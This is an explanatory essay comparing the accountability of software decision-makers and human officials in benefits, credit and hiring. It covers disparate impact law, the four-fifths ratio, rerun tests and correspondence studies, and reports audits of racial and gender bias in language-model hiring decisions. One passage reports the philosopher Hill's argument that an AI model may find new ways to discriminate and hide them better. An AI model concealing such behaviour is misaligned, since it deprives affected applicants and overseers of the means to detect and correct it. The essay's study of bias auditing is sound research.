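# Are Machine Decision-Makers Easier to Hold Accountable than the Human Officials They Replace?

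## What does it take to hold a decision-maker to account?

Loan officers, recruiters, judges and caseworkers long decided who got a loan, a job, release before trial or help with the rent. Software now makes some of these decisions outright and guides many more. Scholars disagree about whether this helps people who think a decision was unfair. Some argue that unfairness has become easier to find and prove, because an investigator can run the same case through a program twice but cannot do that with a human mind. Others answer that trade secrecy, unreadable models and responsibility scattered across several organisations cancel the gain. Much of the dispute depends on what accountability requires.

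### Actor and forum

Writers on algorithms mostly take their definition of accountability from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about European Union institutions by Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration. Bovens complained that the term had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and he narrowed it to a relation between two parties. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be one official or a whole organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist.

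Bovens argues that accountability requires possible consequences, though they need not follow in every case. Without that possibility, the actor is only volunteering information. He avoids the word "sanction" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but can still secure redress. He also argues that transparency is not enough. An agency could publish its software's full source code and remain unaccountable if no particular forum had the job of examining the code and the agency had no duty to answer to anyone about it.

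### One refused claim, decided twice

Suppose a woman claims housing benefit, and a caseworker refuses because he counts monthly transfers from her brother as income, when her brother is actually repaying a loan. She appeals to a tribunal, and the case fits the definition easily. The caseworker, or the agency that employs him, is the actor, and the tribunal is the forum. He must explain why he treated the transfers as income, and the tribunal can question him, decide that he misapplied the rules and order the agency to pay. His explanation is the weak point, because he may have handled forty claims that week and remember nothing about hers, and he may have come up with the reason in his file note after he had decided.

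Now suppose the agency replaces him with a program that scans bank statements and counts every regular deposit as income. The woman gets the same refusal, with the same error. The program cannot be the actor in Bovens's sense, since it is neither a person nor an organisation. It has no duty to explain the decision, and nobody can fine or dismiss it. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024), a survey that applies Bovens's scheme to AI, lists developers, deployers, manufacturers and users as possible actors, with a court, a supervisor or an auditor as the forum. For the housing claim, the possible actors are the agency (the deployer, which uses the system on people), the company that built the program (the vendor), the official who approved the rule about deposits, and whoever signed off her file, if anyone did. Strictly speaking, then, nobody holds a machine to account. The question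 is whether the people behind a decision become easier or harder to hold to account when they make it through a machine.

The conduct under scrutiny also changes, from a caseworker's single refusal to months of choices by the agency about which data to use, how much testing to do before launch, and whether to keep going after the first complaints. The agency's answers depend on what it wrote down, and *Accountability Capture* (2025) points out that on Bovens's model any record can support accountability if it helps an actor give an account to a forum. Software has a potential advantage here because it can log every deposit it counted, which is more than most caseworkers would put in a file. But the agency has to keep the log, and the tribunal has to be allowed to see it.

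The woman's position is slightly odd, because she starts the process, but the forum is the tribunal, not her. Two papers would give people like her a firmer position. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that those who have suffered harm, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party, alongside the developers or operators of a system and the regulators who oversee them, with courts often arbitrating disputes about harm. These proposals matter because, if the regulator is the only forum, the matter ends when the regulator is satisfied or too busy to pursue it.

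### Four tasks

Somebody has to detect the fault, explain the decision, attribute responsibility and correct what went wrong before the woman gets her money and the agency stops making the same mistake with other claimants. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a similar list from the political scientist Johan Olsen: establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, judging conduct and the reasons for it, and having the means to sanction.

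Detecting a fault means finding that a decision, or a pattern of decisions, falls short of a standard. The claimant may spot a single bad refusal from her letter. Detecting a fault that shows only across thousands of cases requires an audit, which systematically tests decisions, or the process that produces them, against a stated standard. What an auditor can find depends on their access, which ranges from submitting test cases to reading the code.

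Explaining a decision means giving a faithful account of what produced it. People and organisations can both offer reasons that sound right but had nothing to do with the outcome. A caseworker's tidy file note can be as unfaithful as a standard letter from a computer.

Responsibility is hard to attribute because of what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Many officials work on a policy, and they move on before their ideas go wrong, so an organisation's conduct becomes a mixture of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A forum can respond by holding the organisation liable as a whole, by blaming whoever is at the top, by picking any member to answer for all, or by judging each person on his or her own contribution. Bovens considers the individual approach far more adequate morally, but holding the organisation liable is easier because the forum need not work out who did what.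 A minister can answer for every caseworker in the department, but software also involves the vendor's engineers, who work for a different organisation.

Correction requires both redress for the woman, which here means her back payments, and a change in how the agency treats deposits, which everyone else needs. A tribunal can order the payment but leave the rule in place, and then the next claimant whose brother gives them money has to appeal too.

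The answer need not be the same for all four tasks. A system might make faults much easier to detect while making it harder to determine who should be held accountable for them.

### What counts as a machine decision

Software systems differ greatly in how much of them a person can read. In a rule-based program, such as the housing program, people write the decision rules and can read them. *Select Issues* (2023) gives another example, a hiring chatbot that asks candidates about their qualifications and rejects those who do not meet preset requirements. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces federal law against discrimination at work, issued this guidance and has since removed it from its website.

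A scorecard assigns points to a short list of facts. A lender might add points for years in the same job, subtract some for missed payments and approve anyone above a cutoff. Statisticians may have worked out the points from past loans, but a clerk could still add them up by hand.

A learned model has a decision rule that a computer fitted to data, and the rule may have no readable form. The fraud system that blocks a bank card on the first day of a holiday is usually a learned model. A computer derived its rule from patterns that tended to precede fraud in past transactions, and no engineer wrote a rule for that particular purchase. In hiring, according to the EEOC, the developer relies partly on the computer's own analysis of data to determine the criteria.

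A large language model is trained on vast amounts of text and responds in text to instructions written in ordinary language. A recruiter who pastes twenty CVs into ChatGPT and asks for the best five is using one. Anyone can read the recruiter's request, but it does not show how the model picks the five names, and a second run may produce a different five. The model will also give reasons if asked, but these may or may not reflect how it made the selection.

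Many decisions come from a person and a system together. The EEOC's 2023 guidance covered tools that "make or inform" decisions, but such mixed decisions are older than AI. The EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) describes hiring an administrative assistant through an application form, an interview, a written test, a medical examination, a background check and a further interview with the supervisor. Today a program might do the first screening and a manager the last interview. The manager may still have discretion, meaning freedom to choose among outcomes that the rules leave open, but only over the candidates the program let through. In a welfare office, the caseworker may sign every decision but almost never depart from the score on the screen, so it would be misleading to call those decisions either human or machine decisions.

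### Treatment, impact and proxies

The fault in the housing case was a mistake about income. Much of the research on hiring, credit and bail is about discrimination instead, and US law distinguishes two forms of it. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. A caseworker who asks only Black claimants for extra documents does this, and so does an agency whose program deducts points from claimants for being women.

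Disparate impact occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face has an unjustified unequal effect on a protected group. The Supreme Court first recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. According to the lawyers de Kervor and Levine (2026), the company's high school diploma and aptitude test requirements disproportionately kept Black employees out of its better-paid jobs, though nobody had proved that it chose the tests for that purpose. Since 2025, federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the doctrine, but it remains in the employment statute and private plaintiffs can still sue under it.

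Under the employment statute, a disparate impact is unlawful only if it is unjustified, so an employer whose test has one can still win the case. Such a case usually involves three questions, which the EEOC illustrates with a test of physical agility. Does the test screen out women disproportionately? If so, can the employer show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity? And if the employer can, is there a less discriminatory alternative, another test that predicts performance about as well and excludes fewer women?

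Proxies make the line between disparate treatment and disparate impact harder to draw. A proxy is an input that can stand in for a protected trait because the two are correlated. In a segregated city, a postcode carries a good deal of information about race, so deleting race from the data does not remove it from the decision. An employer who picks postcodes in order to keep Black applicants out is practising disparate treatment indirectly. A learned model may select the same postcodes only because they predicted repayment or job tenure in old data. The model has no motive, so any intent has to be found in the people who chose the inputs, or who saw the results and kept using the model.

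If correlation alone made a criterion a proxy, a great many criteria would count, since almost any useful fact about a person correlates with some protected trait. Yet Justice Department guidance from July 2025, which de Kervor and Levine quote, used the phrase "unlawful proxies" for neutral criteria that merely correlate with a protected trait, as well as for those that someone uses in place of the trait. The two lawyers point out that this is hard to reconcile with the same administration's rejection of disparate impact.

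### The impact ratio

The usual first measurement of unequal effect is simple division. Suppose an employer selects 30 of 100 applicants from one group and 50 of 100 from another. The selection rates are 0.30 and 0.50. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group:

0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6

The traditional threshold is four-fifths, or 0.8. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978 and which were still in the 2024 edition of the federal regulations (EEOC, 2024). Under the guidelines, the agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, their term for a substantially lower selection rate. The employer in the example would have needed to select 40 people from the first group to reach the threshold. The EEOC has been planning to drop the guidelines. According to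 the law firm Ogletree (2026), the EEOC's agenda projected a final withdrawal in November 2026, effective in January 2027, which would leave the disparate-impact statute itself unchanged.

In 1979 the EEOC and its partner agencies called the threshold a rule of thumb for keeping their attention on serious discrepancies. They did not intend it as a legal definition, and they added that a finding of adverse impact "is not purely arithmetic". A ratio of 0.6 does not prove that anyone intended to discriminate, or show whether the job justified the selection method.

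A ratio of 0.6 may not even rule out chance. Selecting 3 of 10 people from one group and 5 of 10 from another also gives 0.6, and one more selection from the first group would raise the ratio to 0.8. By a standard significance test, the gap between the groups' selection rates is about 2.9 standard errors in the larger example, which chance would rarely produce, but about 0.9 in the smaller one, which chance would often produce. The guidelines allow for this, and also for recruiting drives that bring in an unusual pool of applicants.

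Passing the threshold is no more conclusive than failing it. If a large employer selects 4,500 of 10,000 applicants from one group and 5,000 of 10,000 from another, the ratio is 0.9, well above the threshold, but the gap between the selection rates is about seven standard errors. The EEOC's text says that differences too small to fail the threshold can still count as adverse impact when they are significant in both statistical and practical terms. This matters more for software than for a single recruiter because software handles so many more cases. The calculation also leaves out people whom the employer discouraged from applying. The 1979 answers did not require employers to compare subgroups, so a firm could pass for women and for Black applicants while rejecting most Black women. The 2023 guidance did count such combinations.

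The result also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. Suppose a welfare agency approves 98 of every 100 claims from one group and 90 of every 100 from another. The ratio of approval rates is about 0.92, well above the threshold, but the agency refuses claims from the second group five times as often.

When people and software share a decision, the ratio for the whole process can hide what each part did. Suppose the 30 and the 50 in the first example are applicants whom a program selected for interview, and managers then hire 15 from each group. The final ratio is 1.0, although the program's own ratio was 0.6. Under the guidelines, federal agencies look first at the final ratio, or "bottom line", and would not usually go on to examine the program. But if an employer keeps no figures and a group is under-represented in the job, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing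 data.

A comparison between groups also misses any fault that affects every group equally. If the housing program wrongly refuses one in ten claimants in each group and decides all other claims correctly, and the groups are otherwise similar, the impact ratio is 1.0 even though a tenth of the claimants still cannot pay their rent.

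## Why were programs thought easier to inspect than people?

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, was at an academic meeting where some social scientists took it as obvious that using algorithms in a decision reduces accountability and makes bias more likely. He tended to believe the opposite, and explained why in *Algorithms can be more accountable than people*, a blog post for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. In Felten's example, a person decides who gets an award, and an investigator wants to know whether he was fair to a disadvantaged group. She can ask him, but he may lie, or he may wrongly believe he was fair.

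Felten argued that a program gives someone checking for bias against Group G better options than a human official does. She can check that nobody gave the program the applicants' group. She can collect statistics on whether the program, or some part of it, has a disparate impact on Group G. She can also change the group field, run the program again and see whether the result changes. Much of the later case for programs builds on this rerun test, in which the same case is run again with one input changed.

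Withholding or changing the group field tests for disparate treatment, while the statistics measure disparate impact. A program can easily pass one test and fail the other.

### A worked example

Suppose an employer screens applicants with a formula that a clerk could work out by hand:

score = 5 × years in work − 10 if there was a gap of more than a year

The pass mark is 20. For simplicity, this example assumes that everyone has worked for five years. An applicant without a gap scores 25 and passes, and an applicant with a gap scores 15 and fails. In Group A, 20 of 100 applicants have a gap, compared with 50 of 100 in Group G.

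The application form records each person's group, but the formula does not use it, so every score stays the same if the investigator flips the group field for all 200 people. Yet 80% of Group A pass and only 50% of Group G, so the impact ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 0.625. The difference in pass rates is about 4.4 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

To find the cause, she can delete the gap term and run the 200 cases again. Everyone then scores 25 and passes, and the ratio is 1.0, so the gap term accounts for the whole disparity. She can also reduce the deduction from 10 to 5, which gives people with a gap exactly 20 points, enough to pass.

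It is harder to tell whether the employer had a good reason for the deduction. The employer rejected everyone with a gap, so it has no record of how such people do the job. This is the selective labels problem (employers see outcomes only for the people they hire), and rerunning the program won't supply the missing data.

A bad analysis of the figures can also hide the disparity. Suppose a statistician compares only people with the same gap status. Among those without a gap, everyone in both groups passes, and among those with one, nobody does, so the two groups seem to get identical treatment. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing similarly qualified people instead, a method that also applies to human decisions. If people with gaps turned out to do the job as well as anyone else, this method would count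 the formula as discriminatory, even though the formula ignores the group field.

### The same enquiry with a human scorer

If a recruiter replaced the formula, read the 200 files and passed the same people, the group pass rates would still be 80% and 50%, with a ratio of 0.625. So one of Felten's tests works just as well on people, provided that somebody kept the results.

With files as simple as these, the investigator could also guess the recruiter's rule, since she would see that he rejected everyone with a gap and nobody else. Real files are messier. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019), by a computer scientist, two economists and a law professor, describes a hypothetical firm that has hired ten people into a job over five years and could compare them on 20 plausible qualifications. Nobody could tell from those records whether the firm had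 favoured one group over similarly qualified people from another.

The rerun test mostly fails with a human recruiter. If the investigator hands back a file with the applicant's group changed, the recruiter may recognise it or guess her purpose. She could send matched fictitious applications to many recruiters (a correspondence study), but that shows how recruiters behave on average, not why this one rejected this applicant. She also cannot delete the gap term from his reasoning. She could black out the employment dates and ask him to decide again, but he would then be making new decisions, perhaps on other grounds, and the new pass rates would not establish what drove the old ones.

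So the program's advantage is narrower than Felten's list suggests. The investigator can take the process that made the decisions, change one thing and hold the rest constant. That is still a large advantage, because the investigator can then demonstrate what was only a suspicion about the gap term.

The formula does not reveal the motive of whoever wrote it. That person may have thought that gaps predict unreliability, or may have wanted fewer people from Group G and noticed that a deduction for gaps would achieve this. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that, for claims of intentional discrimination under the US Constitution, courts ask whether someone chose a practice because of its adverse effects or in spite of them. To answer that, the investigator still has to question people and read their emails.

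### The trainer and the screener

In the example a person picked the number 10, but much of the later debate concerns learned models. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that these involve two algorithms. The trainer uses past cases to produce the screener, which scores applicants. On this account, the screener follows mechanically from the choices people made for the trainer, though people often worry that it might be doing anything at all. Those choices are which outcome to predict, which inputs to offer, and how to train the model, including which past cases to use.

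A program gives an investigator definite places to look. A manager can say simply that he wants "good workers", but nobody can train a model without specifying an outcome for it to predict. If a police force trains a model to predict arrests, the model will rank applicants differently from one that predicts rapport with the community. The investigator can ask why the force chose arrests, and whether its performance reviews have ever treated arrests as the main measure of an officer's work. She can also retrain the model on the other outcome and measure how the disparity changes.

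She can also check for tampering, such as a secret deduction of points from every woman. An outside expert can train a separate model on the same data, with the same inputs and outcome. If it predicts much better than the firm's model, something is wrong with the firm's, though the fault may be bad engineering rather than malice. This check doesn't work for the handwritten formula, because its deduction of 10 didn't come from data. A learned model may therefore be easier to examine in this respect than a rule anyone can read.

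Kleinberg and colleagues also cast doubt on withholding the group field. They imagine a firm whose managers rate men sensibly but give every woman the lowest rating. A model that cannot see sex has to assume that a rating means the same for everyone, and so it underestimates women. A model that can see sex may discover that the ratings are useless for women and ignore them. The first model passes Felten's check, but the second is fairer to women. (It may also count as disparate treatment.)

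All this depends on what the 2019 paper calls "appropriate requirements", under which firms must store every component, including the training data, and make it available for examination and experiment. Without safeguards, the paper warns, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Sunstein and his co-authors (2020) wrote that algorithms as people then applied them could increase the risk of discrimination, but could "potentially" make it easier to detect if the law changed. This work is largely an argument for rules that most firms did not have to follow, and readers who cite it as showing that algorithms are transparent leave out that condition.

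### Reading, testing and proving

Felten also co-wrote a law review article that expresses less confidence in inspection. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) argues that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient. Its example is Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk and went unnoticed for two years in code that anyone could read. The code for a learned model may show only the training method, not the rule that training produced.

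Testing has limits too. The formula in the example has so few possible inputs that the investigator could try them all in a moment. But a form with 30 yes-or-no questions has more than a billion possible combinations of answers, and testing one combination does not guarantee what the result will be for similar ones. Still, a blog summary of the article (2016) says that testing from the outside can help with certain kinds of discrimination, if done properly and on a broad set of inputs.

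Kroll and colleagues add a worry that Felten's post doesn't address, which is that an applicant may read the published formula, work out her own score and still not know whether the employer used it on her. She wants what they call procedural regularity, meaning that the decision-maker announced a set of rules and applied them consistently. Rerunning a program is a useful test only if that program made the decision. They propose designing systems from the start to leave evidence of what they did, including cryptographic evidence that can keep the rule itself secret. They accept that a regular procedure may still be a bad one. An employer could apply the gap formula consistently and still get a ratio of 0.625 every year.

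In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), a reply to the article, Pauline Kim objects that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code. She seems right about the example, since the formula doesn't explain why half of Group G have gaps. They may have been looking after children, or other employers may have turned them away. Even if the employer can prove that it followed its rule, somebody still has to look at who passes and who fails.

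### Early objections

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron wrote about government systems that had already gone wrong. She said that programmers routinely change rules when they translate them into code, and so make new policy that the public cannot see or debate. A later article, *The Automated Administrative State*, attributes such errors in benefits systems to mistakes or inattention more often than to malice. Changing a person's recorded group to see whether the decision changes would not reveal such a mistake if it affected everybody alike. Someone would have to compare the code with the regulations to find it.

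Citron also found that automated benefits systems in Colorado and Texas did not record the facts and rules behind each small decision. Felten could fairly reply that this was a choice, not a consequence of using computers. His argument answers less well her point that hearing officers tend to presume the computer is right. A claimant may therefore be worse off when a computer makes an error than when a caseworker makes the same one, because the officer would more readily doubt the caseworker.

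An expert could explain the system's logic to the officer, but experts are expensive. When US courts decide how much procedure a person is owed, they weigh its cost against its likely benefit. Citron argues that this test suits software badly, because working out a system's logic has a high fixed cost, while the benefit builds up over many wrong decisions. One claimant's food stamps will rarely justify the expert's fee, even if the same bug has cut off thousands of people.

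Frank Pasquale, another law professor, who wrote *The Black Box Society*, is better known for his objection to secrecy. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) warn that scoring systems could "launder" biased and arbitrary data into scores that stigmatise people. Felten's answer on secrecy was that a decision without an explanation is opaque whether a person or a machine made it, and that a company that hides its algorithm has chosen to do so. That is true, but it does not help a rejected applicant much, because she has no say in the company's choice. Still, the two sides are closer than they look, because Citron and Pasquale want regulators to be able to test scoring systems, and there would be little point in that if the systems were impossible to inspect.

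Some of the sharpest objections came from commenters on Felten's post. One described an aunt, a biology professor, who handed over her students' marks and asked how to weight each test and piece of homework so that particular students would get particular grades. If she had published the weights, they would have looked neutral. Someone could write the gap formula the same way, by trying different deductions until it failed the people they had in mind. So an investigator needs a record of how the formula was chosen as well as the formula itself, because rerunning the formula shows only what it does.

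Another commenter wrote that organisations often use algorithms to justify inflexibility and to give authority some legitimacy. Felten agreed, and thought this was a reason to stop treating algorithms as something magical that excuses secrecy. A further reply was that algorithms might not be inherently unaccountable but were almost certain to be so in practice. That disagreement is about how organisations behave, so an argument about what programs make possible cannot settle it.

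### Is it a double standard?

Felten claimed that programs are more transparent than people. A more modest defence is that programs need only be about as transparent as people. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how much anyone can learn about a human decision.

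Zerilli and colleagues think a good explanation of an automated decision should resemble the ones people give each other. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means explaining behaviour by beliefs and goals. An example is "It refused the claim because it took the transfers for income." A printout of a model's internal numbers would not explain the decision in this way, and few claimants would want one.

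Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) reply that some situations do call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. One is a malfunction caused by a technical detail, where only an explanation of how the system works is enough. Suppose the housing program reads pence as pounds, so that a deposit of £15.00 becomes £1,500. The sort of reason a caseworker would give, "Refused because income was over the limit", would accurately report what the program calculated but would not help anyone find the bug.

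The philosopher Scott Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that even if opaque AI is as transparent as a person, this does not make the worry about its opacity mistaken. He argues that human opacity is stable and much the same from one person to the next, while AI systems have different data and goals and change quickly. He expects people to go on being racist in predictable ways, but thinks a model may find new ways and hide them better. This example is more relevant to decisions such as loan applications than his other one, an AI that turns the universe into paper clips. But Hill asserts that human opacity is uniform without measuring it, and two recruiters in the same office can have very different prejudices.

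There are also practical reasons to ask more of programs. A mistake in a program can affect every claim in the system, not only the claims on one caseworker's desk. And an agency can store a program's inputs, often at reasonable cost, but nobody can store a caseworker's train of thought. It seems fair to ask for a record where one is available. This reply depends on Felten's claim that programs are easier to inspect, so it cannot support that claim.

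### What the claim depends on

Rerunning a program shows how a decision was made only if the program actually made it. Suppose managers can overrule the gap formula, and they pass 15 of the 20 applicants it failed in Group A but only 5 of the 50 it failed in Group G. The final pass rates are 95% and 55%, a ratio of about 0.58, but rerunning the formula still gives 0.625 because it leaves out the managers' changes. Kleinberg and colleagues note that, with proper regulation, an investigator could see exactly which cases people overrode. To find out why, she would still have the old problem of relying on people to explain their decisions.

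Somebody must also have kept records of the inputs, the version of the program and anything else that affected the result. Kroll and colleagues mention programs that use the time of day to start a random process, so nobody can reproduce the output without knowing the time. They add that logs are ordinary files, which people can rewrite. Search engines and advertising systems may retrain so fast that no snapshot survives. Large language models can give a different answer each time, but *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, a 2026 essay by Kim and Eisler that revives the case for programs, argues that the overall pattern of answers stays stable. An investigator could therefore run each version of a CV many times and compare the rates. This would show a tendency but could not recover the answer that a particular applicant got.

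The records are of little use unless someone independent can access them. Kim and Eisler think disparate-impact law is better suited to algorithms than to people, yet no wave of successful lawsuits has followed. They think this is because applicants often do not know an algorithm screened them, and see only their own result. Public agencies may not be able to help, because many buy their systems from vendors who want to keep the workings secret.

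The tests also have to reveal how the system behaves. One of Felten's commenters doubted that they would for machine learning, where belonging to Group G might lower a person's chances by something like 1% through a combination of other inputs. If the pass rates are around 50%, an investigator needs about 20,000 cases from each group before a difference of one percentage point reaches two standard errors. A caseworker who decides forty claims a week would take about 19 years to decide all 40,000, while a program might take an afternoon. But the cases must be realistic. If the model relies on some combination of job history and postcode, invented applicants will expose this only if they combine the two as real members of Group G do. The investigator therefore probably needs real files and a record of who belongs to which group.

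Somebody also has to answer for the result. John Millington, another of the commenters, told Felten that if he had no power over a decision-maker, it made no difference whether the decision came from human whim or a pitiless algorithm. He called transparency a separate issue. Even if the investigator in the example proves that the deduction for gaps keeps half of Group G out, the employer can keep using that deduction.

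## Is hiring software easier to test for bias than a recruiter?

Hiring is a good place to compare people with software, because researchers have run almost the same experiment on both. In this experiment, called a correspondence study, researchers submit matched fictitious applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the applicant's name. An employer can always say that a real applicant it rejected was weaker in some way the records don't show. In a correspondence study, the researchers know how strong each application is because they wrote it.

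### How a correspondence study works

The best-known example is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan. In 2001 and 2002 they answered newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They started from real CVs that job seekers had posted online and removed the names and contact details. They moved each CV to the other city and changed the schools and employers to match, so that it would not resemble a real local applicant's CV. Then they sorted the CVs into a stronger and a weaker pool.

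To choose names, they searched Massachusetts birth certificates from the 1970s for first names that were far more common in one racial group than in the other. They also asked people in Chicago to guess a person's race from each name, and dropped the few names that people did not link to the expected race. Maurice and Jerome, for instance, were distinctively Black names in the birth records, but many people did not see them as such.

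The researchers sent four CVs in response to a typical advertisement, two strong and two weak. They randomly chose one strong CV and one weak CV to carry a name such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and gave the others names such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. Then they waited for employers to leave messages.

They sent 4,870 CVs, half with each kind of name. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. Applicants with white-sounding names therefore got 50% more callbacks, an advantage that Bertrand and Mullainathan equate to about eight extra years of experience. Better qualifications did not close the gap. A stronger CV raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for applicants with white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for those with Black-sounding names, and that smaller rise could easily be chance.

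Because the researchers assigned the names at random, the names must have caused the average gap. It is much harder to tell whether any one employer discriminated. For 83% of the advertisements, nobody got a callback. The CVs also differed, so an employer who rang Emily but not Lakisha may just have preferred Emily's CV. About 8% of employers favoured the white-sounding names and 3.5% favoured the Black-sounding ones, but some of the apparent favouritism in both directions was probably luck.

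### Which employers discriminate?

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), the economists Kline, Rose and Walters applied repeatedly to the same companies to find out which ones discriminated. They aimed to apply for 125 entry-level jobs at each of 108 very large firms, with every job in a different county and eight applications per job. Between October 2019 and April 2021 they sent 83,643 applications. Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with distinctively white names within 30 days and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 2.1 percentage points.

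Firms varied widely around that average. The 20% of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the callbacks that Black applicants lost. Men and women did about equally well overall, but only because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. Racial gaps were much smaller at firms whose callbacks came from a few central phone numbers, which suggests the way a company organises its recruiting matters.

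Kline and colleagues concluded that 23 of the firms discriminated against Black applicants. They used a statistical method that should wrongly flag about one firm in a list of 23. They estimated that these firms accounted for nearly 40% of the lost contacts.

*A Discrimination Report Card* (2024) named 97 of the firms and graded them on how much more often each one contacted white applicants than Black applicants. The typical firm favoured white names by roughly 10%, but the typical standard error was about as large, so most firms were hard to tell apart. Twenty-one seemed to favour Black names, which chance could explain. There were only three grades, and most firms got the middle one. AutoNation and Genuine Parts, which trades as Napa, got the worst grade, with an average estimated gap of 24%. The fourteen firms with the best grade averaged 3%.

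The grades became more informative once the researchers took each firm's industry into account, and nine firms got the worst grade. Disney was one of them, even though its raw figures showed a slight advantage for Black applicants. Those figures were so noisy that the method relied heavily on how other retailers had behaved, because most of the Disney jobs were in its shops. This is a reasonable way to predict where discrimination is likely, but a strange basis for accusing Disney of it. Kline and colleagues say that the grades are not a legal finding.

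Names are also an imperfect signal of race. A recruiter might react to the social class a name suggests, or might not notice the name at all. The evidence on class is fairly reassuring. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relation between a name's callback rate and the typical education of mothers of children with that name. When Kline and colleagues ranked their 76 first names by employer response rate alone, only eight of the top 38 were distinctively Black. But neither experiment covers Black applicants whose names don't suggest their race, or jobs that people find through friends. Both also stop at the first phone call, so they can't detect discrimination by a manager who interviews everyone but hires only white candidates.

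### How much evidence it takes

Suppose an investigator wants to detect a gap of 2.1 points when employers contact about 24% of applicants overall. She wants an 80% chance of detecting it, and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no gap. If the applications are independent, the standard formula gives

applications per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 0.021² ≈ 6,500

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The product 0.24 × 0.76 measures how much a yes-or-no outcome varies when about a quarter of the answers are yes. She needs about 13,000 applications altogether, and detecting a gap half as large would take four times as many.

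Kline and colleagues sent each firm at most about 1,000 applications, or 500 per group. By the same formula, a sample of that size would reliably detect only gaps of at least about 7.6 points, more than three times the average. They could still flag 23 firms because some gaps were large and because their method uses the results for all the firms to interpret each firm's results.

If a recruiter fills 40 vacancies a year and an investigator sends eight fictitious applications for each, she will need about 40 years to test him for bias. *Reasonable Doubt* (Kline and Walters, 2020) proposes that a regulator send only ten applications to each job and investigate only the most suspicious patterns. It estimates that this would catch 7–10% of the jobs where employers discriminate, with a false-alarm rate below 0.2%. This could help a regulator decide where to look first, although it would miss at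 least nine in ten of those jobs.

### Running the experiment on language models

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) were among the first to adapt the method to language models, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. They obtained applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district through a public records request, and used the 801 that included both a CV and a video interview. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes, by changing names, pronouns and other clues. Then they asked eight models to rate each version from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

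The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above white ones. Developers adjust a model's behaviour after its initial training, partly to remove bias, and the published version of the study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), suggests that they may have overcorrected. The models tested are now old, but the audit's design has lasted.

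Some later studies were much larger. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes one by An and colleagues, who had five models score about 361,000 invented CVs out of 100. All five favoured women, and most penalised Black men. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scored Black women 0.38 points above white men with the same qualifications, and Black men 0.30 points below them. Comparing all Black applicants with all white ones would have hidden most of that penalty, because the higher scores for Black women offset it.

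Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) copied the employer experiment most closely in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They built CVs the way Kline and colleagues had, matched them to about 6,000 real job postings, and had 14 models decide whether to offer each applicant a phone interview. They tested each model on 24,024 pairs in which only the name differed. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, selected applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often, almost exactly the gap that Kline and colleagues had measured among employers.

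Of the 13 newer models, seven clearly favoured Black names, by between 0.6 and 3.0 points. Two more did so by about 0.4 points, but with so many models tested, those results could be chance. The other four showed no significant gap. Most of the newer models also favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, which fits the overcorrection theory, but they tested only one model from 2023. It is safer to conclude that the gap depends on the model and can run in either direction.

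The GPT-3.5 Turbo result also shows why testing software takes far fewer trials than testing employers. The model gave the same answer to both halves of about 94% of the pairs. In the other 1,396 pairs, it chose the white name 953 times and the Black name 443 times. The difference of 510, out of 24,024 pairs, is the 2.12-point gap. An employer's callbacks also depend on the CV, the week and the other applicants, which adds noise to the comparison. Here both names had the same CV, which removed most of that noise. With answers differing in only about 6% of pairs, about 1,000 pairs would have given an 80% chance of detecting the gap. That is 2,000 questions to a computer, compared with 13,000 applications to employers.

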